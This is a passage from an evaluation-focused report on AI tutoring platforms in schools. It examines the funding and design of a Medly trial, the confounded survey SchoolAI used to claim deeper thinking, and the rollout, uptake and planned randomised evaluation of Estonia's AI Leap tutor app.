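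Little is known about how classes used the Medly platform, because the survey received only six responses from the 39 teachers' trials. Pupils used Medly in lessons in four of the six trials and for homework in two. The most obvious difficulty was logging in, especially on phones. Teachers also reported that some pupils were less willing than others to work through the reasoning instead of looking for an immediate answer.

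Medly commissioned and paid for the evaluation, recruited from schools that already used its platform, and supplied the usage data. WhatWorked Education, an evaluation organisation, ran the study with researchers from Durham University and reports no other connection with Medly. Schools that already use a product may use it better than new customers would.

Harrison and colleagues argue for many small, quick trials because a product can change before the results of a large trial appear. Each trial would record the version it tested, and researchers would add its result to a running average. This approach is sensible, but it works only if every trial is published. If a supplier pays for ten trials and releases only the best four, the average will have the same publication bias as the meta-analyses described earlier. A school system could prevent this by publicly listing every trial before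 it starts.

### A survey that compares frequent and infrequent users

SchoolAI, an American company that sells a classroom AI platform, reports differences nearly twice as large as Medly's. In April 2026 it surveyed 1,070 pupils, some of them in primary school, across 36 schools. It compared the 546 who used SchoolAI at least monthly with the 524 who used it rarely or never. Regular users scored 0.58 to 0.65 SD higher in all five areas of the questionnaire, including one on thinking skills. 88% of them said they asked questions about what they were learning, compared with 65% of the others. The company concludes that regular users "think more deeply".

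The survey cannot support that conclusion because it contains no test of thinking, no earlier measurement and no random assignment. Pupils who enjoy school may both use the platform more and describe themselves more favourably. Suppose that 90% of keen pupils and 60% of the rest ask questions in class, whether or not they use the platform. If keen pupils make up 80% of regular users and 20% of rare users, then 84% of regular users and 66% of rare users will ask questions, an 18-point gap that the platform did not cause.

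Other answers in the survey fit this explanation. Regular users were also 19 points more likely to feel they belonged at their school and 21 points more likely to report useful feedback from their teachers. Happier pupils and better teachers are a simpler explanation for these differences than the chatbot, though it might conceivably have caused them. SchoolAI adjusted for pupils' age group and how long their teacher had used the platform, neither of which measures how keen a pupil is or how good a teacher is.

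Harrison and colleagues had similar data from Medly but interpreted them more cautiously. Among pupils with the same earlier score, each extra question answered on Medly was associated with about 0.18 more marks on the final test. The researchers did not attribute this difference to the extra questions, because motivated pupils would probably answer more questions and also revise more in other ways.

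SchoolAI's survey earned a Tier 3 rating under ESSA, the American federal education law. This tier covers studies that find a correlation and make some statistical adjustment for differences between groups, whereas Tier 1 requires an experiment. In a press release, SchoolAI (2026) announced the same rating for a separate two-year study in one Utah school district, which it says showed a 28% improvement in critical thinking. A buyer who sees "ESSA certified" in a brochure should ask which tier the study met. The company could have obtained much stronger evidence from the same 1,070 pupils by giving a random half of each class access one term before the rest and testing everyone at the end of that term.

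### Estonia's AI Leap

Estonia has gone further than most countries in putting a guided tutor into its schools, but it has not yet published results on thinking skills. The programme, AI Leap (*TI-Hüpe* in Estonian), began in 2025. Apolitical's *AI Leap*, a case study for public servants, reports that the first year covered 154 upper secondary schools, about 4,900 teachers and roughly 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11. The budget was €4 million, half from the government and half from private partners.

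From August 2025, teachers had free premium accounts for ChatGPT and Gemini, along with training and regular meetings to compare what worked in lessons. Pupils could not start until late January 2026, after a change in the law allowed schools to use AI applications in teaching. They were given a separate app that OpenAI and researchers at the University of Tartu had built on ChatGPT. If a pupil asks for an essay about Greek gods, the app first asks what the essay is for and whether the pupil is short of time. The developers check the app's behaviour against 19 criteria from educational psychologists, such as whether it prompts pupils to find their own mistakes.

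#### Use and satisfaction

About 900 pupils tried the app in autumn 2025, before its national release. According to Ivo Visak, who runs AI Leap, pupils in the ten pilot schools enjoyed the app and trusted it more, Plantera reports in *AI in education starts with a question, not an answer*.

Later feedback was worse. Park's *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of OpenAI's own education report and related sources, gives an average satisfaction score of 3.07 out of 5 from 182 pupils. The share who would warmly recommend the app was 27.5 percentage points lower than the share who would not. According to Kuulutaja's *TI-Hüppe esimene õppeaasta* (2026), a local newspaper report, pupils complained that the app asked too many questions, and some preferred a chatbot that just gave answers. Visak now expects changes to the app, because one that only asks questions may not appeal to pupils.

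An app can teach pupils even if they are dissatisfied with it. In the English reading trial, pupils preferred the chatbot but learned more from taking notes. Jaan Aru, who leads the study of AI Leap's effects and co-wrote the Estonian experiment on wrong ChatGPT solutions, told Kuulutaja that step-by-step guidance supports learning better, though pupils may not prefer it.

Low use of an app reduces its average effect across pupils. By March 2026, 7,700 of the 20,000 pupils had activated accounts, and just under half of those used the app each week, which is fewer than one in five of all pupils. If regular users gained 0.3 SD and nobody else gained anything, the average gain across all pupils would be about 0.06 SD. A trial would need more than 4,000 pupils per group to detect that, even before allowing for the clustering of pupils within classes.

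Schools also differed greatly in how they carried out the programme. *Tehisaru* (2026), published in the Estonian teachers' newspaper *Õpetajate Leht*, reports that a participant in AI Leap's pupil programme interviewed 22 pupils and 11 teachers at five schools and found that people at some schools could not even create an account. In a master's thesis based on interviews with seven mathematics teachers, Kivi reports that pupils often still used AI to get answers quickly.

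#### The evaluation

The University of Tartu is running a large randomised trial of the app with Stanford University and OpenAI. According to Apolitical, the trial combines standardised tests with pupils' chat logs and tracks their motivation, persistence and learning strategies, with findings due later in 2026. Standardised tests are a good choice, since the logs don't record what pupils do in ordinary ChatGPT. OpenAI's involvement is a weakness, because the company is helping to evaluate a product it helped to build. OpenAI's own education report recommends independent evaluations that a supplier cannot veto, and accepts that accounts, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning, as Park notes.

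Estonia included nearly every upper secondary school in its programme at once, which made the programme's effects harder to measure. Researchers can still compare versions of the app or ways of using it, but they have few similar schools outside the programme for comparison. The government could instead have randomly chosen half of the 154 schools to start a term later. Testing one class in each school would have given 77 classes per group, slightly more than the 70 in the calculation above. Estonia chose national coverage so that every pupil would have the same access, which is a fair aim, but waiting a term would have been a small loss because the app's benefits were unknown.

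The programme had a similar opportunity when it expanded to vocational schools in autumn 2026. Visak said in Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026) that every vocational school he knew of had asked to join. When every school wants to join and training takes months to organise, starting schools in a random order requires almost nothing extra.

AI Leap has been more cautious with younger pupils. Teachers in basic schools, which take pupils up to about 16, are getting training, but their pupils do not have the app yet. Laura Kalda, AI Leap's chief operations officer, told an Irish parliamentary committee that the programme was waiting for an impact study before approaching primary pupils, according to the Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*. The programme should state in advance what result would lead it to withhold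 the app from primary pupils, so that the study can guide the decision.
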